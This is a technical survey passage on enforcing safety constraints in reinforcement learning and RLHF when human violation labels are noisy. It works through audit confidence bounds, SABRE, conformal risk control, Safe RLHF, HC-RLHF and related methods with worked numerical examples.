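Suppose the developers in the running example train a second policy. Reviewers flag 100 of its 10,000 episodes, and auditors confirm 60 of those flags. The auditors then review a random sample of 100 of the 9,900 unflagged episodes and find one violation. The estimated total is $60+9{,}900\times 0.01=159$ violations, or 1.6% of episodes, well under the 3% budget.

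One violation is very little to base an estimate on. If an audit of this size finds $\mu$ violations on average, the probability of finding at most one is about

$$e^{-\mu}(1+\mu),$$

which falls to 5% when $\mu$ is 4.74. The audit is therefore compatible with violations in up to 4.74% of unflagged episodes. Adding the 60 confirmed violations gives a 95% upper bound of 5.3% on the policy's violation rate.

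| Unflagged episodes reviewed | Violations found | Estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| 400 | 3 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 400 | 5 | 1.8% | 3.2% |

An audit of 400 episodes that finds three violations gives a similar estimate, but its upper bound is under 3%. An audit of 100 episodes can't clear the policy even if it finds no violations, because that would take at least 124 clean reviews.

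The bound changes the training signal as well as the final decision. With a step size of 1, using the smaller audit's bound in the multiplier update would raise the penalty weight $\lambda$ by 0.023, while using the larger audit's bound would lower it by 0.005. Using either audit's estimate instead of its bound would lower $\lambda$ by about 0.015.

For the original agent, whose audit found 12 violations among 400 unflagged episodes, the 95% upper bound is 6.7% and the 95% lower bound is 3.7%. Even the lower bound is over the budget, so developers can reject that agent with some confidence.

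Requiring the bound to be under 3% sometimes rejects a good policy. If the second policy's true rate is 1.3%, it would pass an audit of 400 about 82% of the time. A policy at exactly 3% would pass 3.6% of the time, so if developers audited 20 such policies, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one would pass and could be deployed.

The usual remedy is to divide the allowed error among the tests. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does this over $T$ training iterations. Each iteration may fail with probability $\delta$, so the guarantee for the whole run holds with probability at least $1-T\delta$. For 95% confidence over 20 audits, each bound must hold with 99.75% confidence. The bound from the larger audit would then rise from 2.5% to 3.5%, so developers who expect to test many policies need larger audits.

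A confidence bound accounts only for the errors included in its calculation. After a million episodes, the 95% upper bound on the original agent's flag rate would be 2.98%, so developers who ignored missed violations would still let the agent pass.

### How uncertain recall widens the bound

Without an audit, developers could estimate the second policy's violation rate by dividing its confirmed flags by the reviewers' recall. With 60 confirmed flags and a recall of 40%, the estimate is 1.5%. But the recall figure is usually an estimate too, and a cautious bound divides a high value for the flag rate by a low value for recall:

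$$U=\frac{U_{\text{flags}}}{L_{\text{recall}}}.$$

Suppose developers measure recall by hiding known violations among the episodes that reviewers see. The bounds below have at least 95% confidence. When recall is uncertain, the allowed error is split equally between the flag rate and recall.

| What developers know about recall | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| It is exactly 40% | 1.9% |
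| Reviewers caught 80 of 200 planted violations | 2.3% |
| Reviewers caught 8 of 20 planted violations | 4.0% |

The measured recall is 40% in every row, but 20 planted violations are too few to show that the policy satisfies the constraint. The table is also based on the assumption that reviewers catch real violations as often as planted ones.

If developers can't measure recall, they can use the worst case over a plausible range. If recall is between 25% and 60%, the violation rate is at most 2.4%, ignoring sampling error, but extending the range down to 15% raises that upper bound to 4%. The decision then depends entirely on the lower end of the range, which may be little more than a guess.

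Violations that the auditors miss also raise the bound. The 2.5% bound from the larger audit assumes that auditors catch every violation they review. If they might miss half of the unflagged violations they review, the bound rises to 4.4%. They have to catch at least 80% to keep the bound under 3%.

### Acting only where every possible rule agrees

Audits can reject a policy only after it has broken the rule. A stricter goal is never to break it, even during training. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) shows when this is possible. Its algorithm, SABRE, applies a worst-case constraint to every action.

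Suppose the rule forbids automatic payments above some amount, but the agent doesn't know that the limit is 600 dollars. It does know that paying 100 was acceptable and that paying 900 would be a violation. Any limit between these amounts is consistent with what it knows. The set of consistent rules is called the version space,

$$\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{D})=\{f\in\mathcal{F}: f(s,a)=y\ \text{ for every labeled case }(s,a,y)\in\mathcal{D}\},$$

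where $\mathcal{F}$ contains all the rules under consideration. The rules in the version space disagree about payments between 100 and 900 dollars, so the agent pays only invoices of up to 100 and leaves the others to a clerk. After the episode, it can ask whether paying the 500-dollar invoice it saw would have been a violation. If the answer is no, it can pay up to 500 from then on. The agent thus learns about an action without having to try it.

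SABRE searches for useful questions in rounds. Each round starts by fixing the set of policies that are safe under every rule in the version space. Within that set, the algorithm trains a policy that is rewarded only for reaching states where the rules disagree about some action. It runs this policy for a batch of episodes, asks about the disputed actions in the states it saw, and repeats the process several times before updating the set of safe policies. The number of rounds equals the number of steps in an episode, because each round adds roughly one step to the part of an episode in which the agent knows what is safe. SABRE trains a policy for the actual task only after all the rounds are complete.

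Several assumptions make this work:

- The true rule is in $\mathcal{F}$, and the labeler always applies it correctly.
- The agent knows a policy that is safe in every state, such as standing still or calling an expert.
- An existing learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward it receives.
- The environment and the set of possible rules aren't too complex, in a technical sense, for a limited number of questions to settle the disagreements.

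If the true rule is in $\mathcal{F}$, the labels are correct and the safe policy exists, SABRE is certain never to take an unsafe action. If the guarantee's other assumptions also hold, the final policy's reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best safe policy's with high probability. For episodes of $H$ steps, the number of labels grows roughly as $H^2\log(1/\epsilon)$, while the number of episodes grows at least as fast as $H^4/\epsilon$. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 10% to 1% therefore takes at least ten times as many episodes but only about twice as many labels.

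Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small artificial environment with four actions and episodes of five steps. Over 7,000 episodes, it took no unsafe actions and requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. Its final reward was close to that of an ordinary algorithm, which ignored safety and broke the rule many times. SABRE's reward was negative for most of training because it first explored a low-reward path where the rule was quicker to learn. Bennett and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and call SABRE's dependence on a correct $\mathcal{F}$ and a known safe policy a major limitation.

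### What one wrong answer does

SABRE's guarantee depends on exact labels because a single answer can permanently eliminate a rule. In the payment example, suppose the agent asks about 700 dollars and the reviewer fails to notice that this is over the limit. The version space now contains only limits between 700 and 900, which excludes the true limit of 600. Every remaining rule permits a payment of 650, so the agent will make it without asking. It asks only where the rules disagree, so it won't ask the questions that could reveal the mistake. A false alarm does less harm in this example. If the reviewer wrongly called 300 a violation, the agent would stay below 300 and lose some reward.

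Even quite careful reviewers aren't good enough. If they catch 95% of violations and SABRE asks about 20 violating actions, they have only a 36% chance of catching all 20.

A likelihood tolerates wrong labels better than a version space because it makes rules less probable instead of eliminating them. With a recall of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, one unflagged review favours "acceptable" over "violation" by only 1.65 to 1. Starting from even odds, it takes 14 independent reviews without a flag to reach 1,000 to 1. If recall for this kind of violation is just 5%, it takes about 170. Repeated reviews can therefore replace exact labels, but subtle violations require an impractical number of them.

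*Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) allows for noise in the labels. Its method, LoBiSaRL, fits a generalised linear model, such as logistic regression, to the labels and lets the agent act only on a pessimistic estimate of safety. The probability that all remaining steps are safe must be at least $1-\delta$. This is much stricter than requiring that probability for each step separately, because an agent that is safe with 99% probability at each of 100 independent steps completes only 37% of episodes without a violation.

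LoBiSaRL also rejects SABRE's assumption that a safe action always exists, because a car can already be too close to a wall to stop. It instead assumes a known conservative policy that keeps the state from changing quickly, such as driving slowly at constant speed. It then estimates future danger from the environment's randomness and from how far the agent departs from that policy. However, the label noise must be independent and average zero. When false alarms are rare, they don't offset missed violations, so a model trained on raw flags would underestimate danger, and the pessimistic bound would be centred on too low a value.

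### Conformal methods with noisy labels

The bounds so far apply to a given policy. Conformal methods instead choose a threshold for a model's scores, using a calibration set of labeled cases the model didn't train on. They don't require accurate probabilities from the model, but the calibration cases have to resemble the new ones, so developers need a new calibration set when the policy changes.

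Suppose the cost function scores each planned task, and the agent carries out the tasks with scores below a threshold and hands the rest to a clerk. The loss is 1 if the agent goes ahead and breaks the rule, and 0 otherwise. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows how to keep the expected value of such a loss below a limit, provided that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. With $n$ calibration cases, a limit of $d$ and a maximum loss of 1, developers choose the most permissive threshold for which the average calibration loss is at most

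$$d-\frac{1-d}{n}.$$

The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives an example with 1,000 cases and a 10% limit, where the average loss must be at most 9.91%. With 400 cases and a 3% limit, the average must be at most 2.76%, which allows 11 violations.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so it is weaker than a confidence bound. With 11 violations in 400 cases, a 95% upper bound would be 4.6%. Developers who want assurance about their own calibration set need a version with a high-probability bound.

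Several papers added random errors to the calibration labels and found that the methods became more cautious:

| Method | Share of labels reversed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *IntroConformal* | 15% | Withheld claims rose from 25% to 77% |
| *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* | 10% | Questions answered fell from 84.9% to 8.5% |
| *SCOPE* | 20% | Many configurations accepted almost nothing |

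*IntroConformal* (2026) filters false claims about images, *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) decides when a language model should answer, and *SCOPE* (2026) decides when to accept a language model's verdict on two responses. The true error rate stayed within the limit in all these noise tests, and each paper presents the extra caution as a good way to fail. That view is reasonable if the system can hand the rejected cases to someone else, but otherwise a system that answers 8.5% of questions isn't much use.

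The results depend on the errors being symmetric. If the agent breaks the rule in 1% of the tasks it accepts, reversing 5% of the labels raises the apparent violation rate to 5.9%, so the method sets a stricter threshold. If reviewers instead catch 40% of violations and raise no false alarms, the apparent rate falls to 0.4%, and the method sets a looser threshold. *IntroConformal* acknowledges that systematic errors could have this effect but tests only symmetric ones.

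Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) tested both in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*. They studied prediction sets, which list enough possible labels to include the right one with a chosen probability, here 90%. When they calibrated on image labels from one annotator, about 5% of which differed from the majority label, the sets included the majority label about 93% of the time. Random errors in simulated data had a similar effect. But the sets included the right label less than 90% of the time when they changed labels of the rarest class to the most common one, which is the kind of error reviewers make when they miss violations.

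They conclude that correcting for noise is unnecessary except in pathological cases. Yet they also say that relabeling rare cases as common ones is "not uncommon in medical applications", where annotators may mark an abnormal case as normal. This is the error developers should expect in violation labels. The journal version, *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2024), extends the analysis to general losses and gives conditions under which conformal prediction with noisy labels still controls them.

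*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that label noise can raise or lower coverage, depending on how it affects the scores, and corrects for it with a model of the noise. If the noise rates are known, *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) recovers the threshold that clean labels would have given, but it assumes that the noise depends only on the true class. Conformal methods make no assumptions about the model's accuracy, but correcting them for label noise still requires knowing the labels' recall and false-alarm rate.

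### Whether pessimism stops learning

A common objection to cautious constraints is that they can prevent an agent from learning. The agent avoids whatever it is uncertain about, so it never collects the labels that would reduce the uncertainty. At the start of training, nothing has been audited, so the upper bound on the violation rate is 100% and no policy satisfies the constraint.

This is a problem when the agent can learn about an action only by taking it. SABRE avoids the problem by asking a person, but it still needs a safe policy to begin with. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also begins with a cautious policy and keeps it as a fallback. Its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would incur from there on. If the sum would exceed the budget, the cautious policy takes over. Finding the worst case among all plausible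 models of the environment would be intractable, so SOOPER bounds it from above by adding a penalty for uncertainty to the cost at each step. As the agent collects data, the bound tightens and the agent can explore more.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* limits the size of each change to the policy. If the policy is under budget by at least one percentage point with high confidence, an update may use up at most half a point of that margin. Progress slows near the limit, but each step is safe with high probability.

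None of this shows that safe learning is always possible. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) measures the trade-off between losing reward and gaining information when a learner must obey an unknown constraint at every step, and proves that this measure limits what any such learner can achieve in the long run. Where safe actions reveal too little about the others, the objection is correct. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* instead explores using a low estimate of the cost, the mean minus a multiple of the uncertainty. The agent then tries uncertain actions and learns from them, but commits some violations. These are harmless in a simulator but could be expensive with real payments.

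A cautious constraint can also help developers decide whether to collect more labels. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues train a policy under the cautious constraint and check whether it earns enough reward. If it doesn't, they collect more demonstrations, which should permit a looser constraint at the same confidence. In the running example, developers could collect 300 more reviews instead of rejecting the second policy.

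Another objection to adding a margin is that it may count the same uncertainty twice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* compared learned costs with true costs in three simulated robot tasks. RLSF's learned cost was far above the true cost, which made its policies too cautious even without a margin. TraCeS's acceptability constraint also builds in caution. But in the same robot tasks, a method that learned costs from ordinary preference comparisons kept the learned cost within its limit while the true cost exceeded the limit. Developers therefore can't leave out the margin on the assumption that a learned cost overestimates the true one.

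Margins can also accumulate over an episode. If the cost estimates for 100 steps have independent errors of equal size, adding up the 95% margins for each step gives a total ten times as wide as the margin needed for a 95% bound on the episode's cost. If the errors all come from misunderstanding the same rule, they don't cancel, and the wider margin is justified. Label errors often have a common cause, so developers can't simply assume independence and use the narrower margin.

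They can avoid much of the double counting by training on their best estimate of the cost and applying one bound at the end, to audited episodes from the finished policy. HC-RLHF, which the next section describes, applies such a bound to a language model. The audit bound of 2.5% for the second policy already covers any mistakes in its learned cost, because auditors judge what the policy did. But this protects only deployment, so during training the agent can still break the rule wherever the best estimate of the cost is too low.

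## Harm labels and safety constraints for language models

A chatbot's response usually counts as one decision, so developers of language models don't have to work out which step of an episode caused the harm. They still have to turn people's judgments of harm into a cost and keep that cost within a limit. Dai and colleagues describe *Safe RLHF* as the first method to bring constrained reinforcement learning into training on human feedback, and most later work changes one stage of its pipeline. In the running example, suppose the 10,000 episodes are chatbot responses and 500 of them break a rule against harmful content.

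### Two kinds of label in one cost model

In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers mark each response as safe or unsafe. A response is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also choose the more harmful of two responses to the same prompt. They separately choose the more helpful response, and these helpfulness choices train the reward model.

The cost model gives each response a score $C$. Let A be the response that the crowdworker judged more harmful and B the other one, and let $h$ be 1 for a response labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe. The training loss for the pair is

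$$-\log\sigma(C_A-C_B)\;-\;\log\sigma(h_A C_A)\;-\;\log\sigma(h_B C_B),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a score into a probability. The comparison term raises A's cost relative to B's. The label terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, as if the crowdworker had compared each response with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is exactly zero.

Dai and colleagues found that both kinds of label helped. The chatbot's harmlessness improved much less when they used an ordinary safety classifier's output as the cost. On balanced test data from three rounds of training, the full cost model correctly ranked 70.4% of pairs and classified 85.8% of responses.

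### What comparisons can't say without a zero point

As with SafeMIL's comparisons of episodes, adding a constant to every cost does not affect how well the costs fit the comparisons, but it can change which responses a fixed limit accepts. If three responses have costs of −3, −1 and 2, a limit of zero accepts two of them. Adding 4 to each cost gives 1, 3 and 6, and the same limit accepts none.

The constant can even differ between prompts, because crowdworkers compare only responses to the same prompt. They may agree on which of two cake recipes is worse and which of two answers about explosives is worse, but these comparisons don't show that both recipes are safe and both answers about explosives are unsafe. The safe-or-unsafe labels supply that information.

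This also means that the two kinds of label fail differently. Suppose people correctly identify the more harmful of two responses 95% of the time, which corresponds to a cost difference of 2.94. If a random 20% of the comparisons are reversed, they are right only 77% of the time, and the learned difference shrinks to 1.21. The order survives, and the errors don't move the zero point. (Reversals that always favour the same kind of response, such as politely worded harmful advice, can change the order.)

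Missed violations move the zero point. With the running example's recall of 40% and false-alarm rate of 1%, the label terms give a clear violation a cost of $\ln(0.4/0.6)=-0.41$ and a clearly acceptable response a cost of −4.6. Every response then has a cost below zero, so a chatbot that broke the rule every time would satisfy the constraint with an average cost of −0.41. Correct comparisons barely help, because even if each violation is paired with an acceptable response and the crowdworker always chooses correctly, the two costs become about −0.38 and −5.5.

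Developers who know the error rates can fix this by moving the limit for a single response. The threshold of 0.205 from the earlier correction corresponds to a cost of −1.36, which is between the two groups.

### From a limit on every response to a limit on the average

Safe RLHF's stated goal is a cost of at most zero for every response. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues constrain the average cost, which is not the same as a violation rate. An adjustable margin can make the limit stricter.

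Suppose violations cost 4 and acceptable responses cost −1. A limit of zero on the average then allows violations in 20% of responses. To enforce the 3% budget, developers would need a limit of

$$0.03\times 4-0.97\times 1=-0.85.$$

The chatbot in the running example, with its 5% violation rate, has an average cost of −0.75 and fails this stricter limit. If training makes its acceptable responses blander, so that they cost −2 instead of −1, the average drops to −1.7 and the chatbot passes with as many violations as before.

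Training Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, with three rounds of Safe RLHF reduced the share of its responses that crowdworkers judged harmful from 53.08% to 2.45% on an evaluation set. Many of the evaluation prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers, so neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary use. The judgments may also contain errors. If the crowdworkers caught 70% of harmful responses and flagged no harmless ones, the true rate after training would be 3.5%.

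The cost model's classification accuracy fell from 95.6% in the first round to 84.5% in the second. The remaining violations may have been harder to recognise, because the second-round responses came from a chatbot already trained for safety and researchers had added prompts that exposed new weaknesses.

### The case for absolute labels

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that training a cost model on comparisons does more harm than good. When two responses are both safe, a comparison still raises the cost of one of them. Five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels.

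In their example, a very safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9, and another safe response loses every comparison with it. With two comparisons for each label, the best-fitting cost for the second response is about 0.1, which is just inside the unsafe region.

The example doesn't match Safe RLHF's published loss, though. In the formula above, each comparison includes label terms for both responses, so the number of label terms grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. With one label term for each comparison, the second response's best cost is −0.45, which correctly classifies it as safe.

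Pandit and colleagues have better evidence that Safe RLHF's cost model rejects too many safe responses. For example, one response told a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. The cost model classified it as unsafe, apparently because of its wording. They replace the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 prompt-response pairs, each labeled safe or unsafe, without using comparisons.

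They report that it agrees with human safety judgments about 92% of the time. To measure this, they generated responses to 1,000 prompts with two chatbots and scored the responses with both cost models. Experts then judged the responses that each cost model had rated safe.

| Chatbot | Cost model | Passed as safe | Experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Certifiable Safe RLHF | 786 | 714 (90.8%) |
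| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 (91.5%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Certifiable Safe RLHF | 898 | 842 (93.8%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 (94.3%) |

The 92% therefore matches the share of passed responses that were actually safe. It leaves out the responses that the model rejected, so it doesn't measure overall agreement. The older cost model does slightly better by this measure, but the new one raises far fewer false alarms. It passed 714 safe responses from the Safe RLHF chatbot, compared with 86 for the older model.

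An error rate of 8% among passed responses is a serious problem for a strict limit. If a chatbot gave only responses that the new cost model passed, between 6% and 9% of them would still be violations by the experts' standard, which is at least twice the 3% budget. The rate could be much lower on ordinary prompts, because the test set includes attempts to trick the chatbot. But it could also rise during training, as the violation rate did in the two-shortcut example.

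Some of the gap between the two cost models may come from their labeling rules rather than their training losses. Pandit and colleagues label anything with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user intends. *CourtGuard* (2026), a system that judges safety against a written policy, disagreed with some labels in PKU-SafeRLHF for a similar reason. Most of the disputed responses contained neutral facts that could still help someone cause harm. PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators had labeled these responses safe, but they were unsafe under a stricter policy.

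Certifiable Safe RLHF also replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty on any excess over the limit:

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

Unlike the fixed penalties in the first section, this penalty is zero below the limit, so a large enough $\lambda$ can hold the policy near the limit without driving its cost to zero. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$ guarantees that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. With a maximum reward of 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, this guarantee calls for a $\lambda$ of at least 1,000. Pandit and colleagues instead chose a moderate value by experiment. At $\lambda=30$, every response they plotted scored as safe, but many became much less helpful.

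Human judges found the resulting chatbot less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 677 of 1,172 prompts and more harmful on 455. The method changes both the cost model and the penalty, and Pandit and colleagues leave separating the effects of these two changes to future work.

### Testing the chatbot before release

Safe RLHF has no final check that the trained chatbot meets its limit on harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds one. Its method, HC-RLHF, splits the prompts into a training set and a held-out test set, then works in two stages.

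In the training stage, the chatbot must satisfy a deliberately pessimistic constraint,

$$\text{mean}(C)+K\cdot\text{SD}(C)\le\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the limit on average cost. The factor $K$ depends on the batch size, the size of the test set and the desired confidence. With batches of 100 responses, 4,000 test prompts and 90% confidence, their formula gives a $K$ of about 0.56, so the mean has to be more than half a standard deviation below the limit.

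The trained chatbot then answers the held-out prompts, and the algorithm uses a t-test to compute an upper confidence bound on the chatbot's average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the chatbot. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and developers can keep the old model. With 4,000 prompts, the margin in this test is only 0.02 standard deviations. Training uses a much larger margin, which makes the chatbot likely to pass.

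The algorithm therefore returns a chatbot that exceeds the limit with probability at most $\delta$ (10% in the experiments). The proof assumes that the test prompts are independent and come from the same distribution as those in deployment, and that the sample mean is approximately normal.

Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on three small language models (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B), using the human preference data behind *BeaverTails*. In 30 trials with the smallest model and a limit of zero, every chatbot passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a larger held-out set. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, so the result only just supports the promised maximum of 10%.

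They then tried stricter limits on LLaMA3.2-3B, with a single run for each. HC-RLHF met all five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. They also used GPT-4o-mini to compare the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response as more harmless on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties. This gap could still be due to chance.

### What the guarantee covers

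The safety test uses scores from the learned cost model, so its guarantee limits the average score, not the rate of harmful responses. In the running example, the cost model scored violations at −0.41 and acceptable responses at −4.6 because reviewers missed most violations. Under that model, a chatbot that breaks the rule in 5% of its responses has an average cost of −4.39. With 4,000 test prompts, the upper bound on the average is −4.37, so the chatbot easily passes a limit of zero.

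Another problem with HC-RLHF is that no human label sets the zero point of its cost scale. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model on comparisons alone, dropping Safe RLHF's label terms, which they think artificially inflate the costs of harmful responses. In a later paper, the same group trained a cost model in the same way and found that the chatbot's average cost was about zero before safety training. If that was also true here, a limit of zero required only that the new chatbot be no more harmful on average than the old one, which may be why all 30 passed.

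The two-stage design doesn't depend on this cost model. Developers could keep the pessimistic training and replace the final test with a human audit like the one that cleared the second policy in the previous section.

### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

An average can hide a few very harmful responses. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, therefore compare the new chatbot's whole cost distribution with that of a reference chatbot, usually the one before safety training. Their method is called RAD. If $Q_\pi(u)$ is the cost below which a share $u$ of the new chatbot's responses fall, and $Q_{\text{ref}}(u)$ is the same for the reference, RAD requires

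$$\int_0^1\max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(u)-Q_\pi(u)\big)\,du\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

The integral adds up the improvements across the distribution. Adding a weight inside the integral lets developers emphasise the most harmful responses, and one choice of weight corresponds to CVaR.

The formula doesn't count any part of the distribution that gets worse. If costs fall by 20 for the safest 95% of responses and rise by 100 for the worst 5%, the unweighted integral is 19. This exceeds the $\kappa$ of 10 used in the experiments, so the chatbot satisfies the constraint. The guarantee of lower risk holds only if no part gets worse, a condition that Chittepu and colleagues say is typically close to true by the end of training. Weighting the worst responses also prevents developers from satisfying the constraint with improvements elsewhere.

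The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, with seven choices of weight and three random seeds each. The cost model scored 93% of Safe RLHF's responses below zero. Five of the seven versions of RAD did better, with the CVaR version reaching 97%, while the unweighted version reached 92%. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost among its worst responses, as intended. On HarmBench, the advantage was small. GPT-4o-mini preferred the CVaR version's responses in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 24.9%, and results varied by several points between seeds.

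RAD's constraint is relative to a reference, so it doesn't need a zero point and its cost model can be trained on comparisons alone. But RAD can't enforce a 3% budget, because a chatbot can be much safer than a harmful reference and still break the rule too often.

### Safety labels without a cost model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. SafeDPO adapts DPO to safety. *Suan* (2026) describes its data as pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, each with a safety label. According to *BSO* (2026), SafeDPO swaps the two whenever the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, so that the safe response is always the preferred one. SafeDPO also adds a margin to such pairs, which *BSO* regards as a heuristic.

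This makes training simpler, but a missed violation can now train the model to prefer the harmful response. Suppose users prefer a harmful response to a safe one. SafeDPO swaps the pair only if reviewers flag the harmful response and pass the safe one. At a recall of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, that happens 39.6% of the time, and in the other 60.4% training still favours the harmful response. With a recall above about 51%, training would favour the safe response in most such pairs, though recall for subtle violations could still be below that level.

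### Adjusting the penalty after training

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, a method that leaves the language model unchanged and uses a small set of prompts and sampled responses to choose a single penalty weight $\lambda$. In this formulation, raising $\lambda$ never increases the expected cost, so a binary search finds the weight at which the cost meets the limit. In the simplest use, the language model writes several responses to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$.

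Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, a harmful response has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a safe one has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. The harmful response scores 2 and the safe one scores 2.5, so the system returns the safe one. If missed labels had lowered the harmful response's cost to −0.4, it would score 3.2 and the system would return it instead.

LARA takes the reward and cost models as given, so its calibration can't detect this error. But developers who improve the cost model can then recalculate one number instead of retraining the chatbot. The link between $\lambda$ and the cost limit applies to methods that score whole responses, while Chittepu and colleagues call $\lambda$ a heuristic for methods that adjust each word as the model writes. Of the methods they applied at this stage, choosing among whole responses worked best, with results close to those of directly fine-tuned models.

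### Tests with deliberately wrong labels

Several papers from 2026 add errors to safety data and measure the effect on the trained model. *CompassDPO* (2026) reversed up to 30% of the comparisons in a subset of PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on clean data. Every method performed worse with the errors. Plain DPO was highly sensitive to them, and two versions of DPO that correct for a uniform error rate still declined noticeably. The paper's own method, which limits the influence of comparisons that conflict with the model's current ranking, did best at every error rate.

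*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) tested DPO with up to 40% of comparisons corrupted and also found that its performance dropped sharply. The most robust method used a separate reward model that wasn't trained on the corrupted comparisons. This supports keeping a source of judgment independent of the ordinary labels, provided that source is accurate about harm.

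*CleanRM* (2026) combines noisy feedback with a small amount of clean feedback, much as an audit supplements ordinary flags. The researchers trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF and used them to fine-tune two chatbots. Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 for safety on HarmBench with no noise correction, and 0.705 and 0.727 with two existing corrections. On FFT, another safety test, CleanRM's score was 79.5% higher than the uncorrected score of 0.287.

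*CompassDPO* and the study of selective geometry control reversed comparisons at random, so like the earlier tests with random errors, they give little evidence about missed violations. To test Safe RLHF or HC-RLHF more directly, researchers could hide most of the unsafe labels for subtle harms, train the chatbot to meet its cost limit, and have careful reviewers count the violations that remain.
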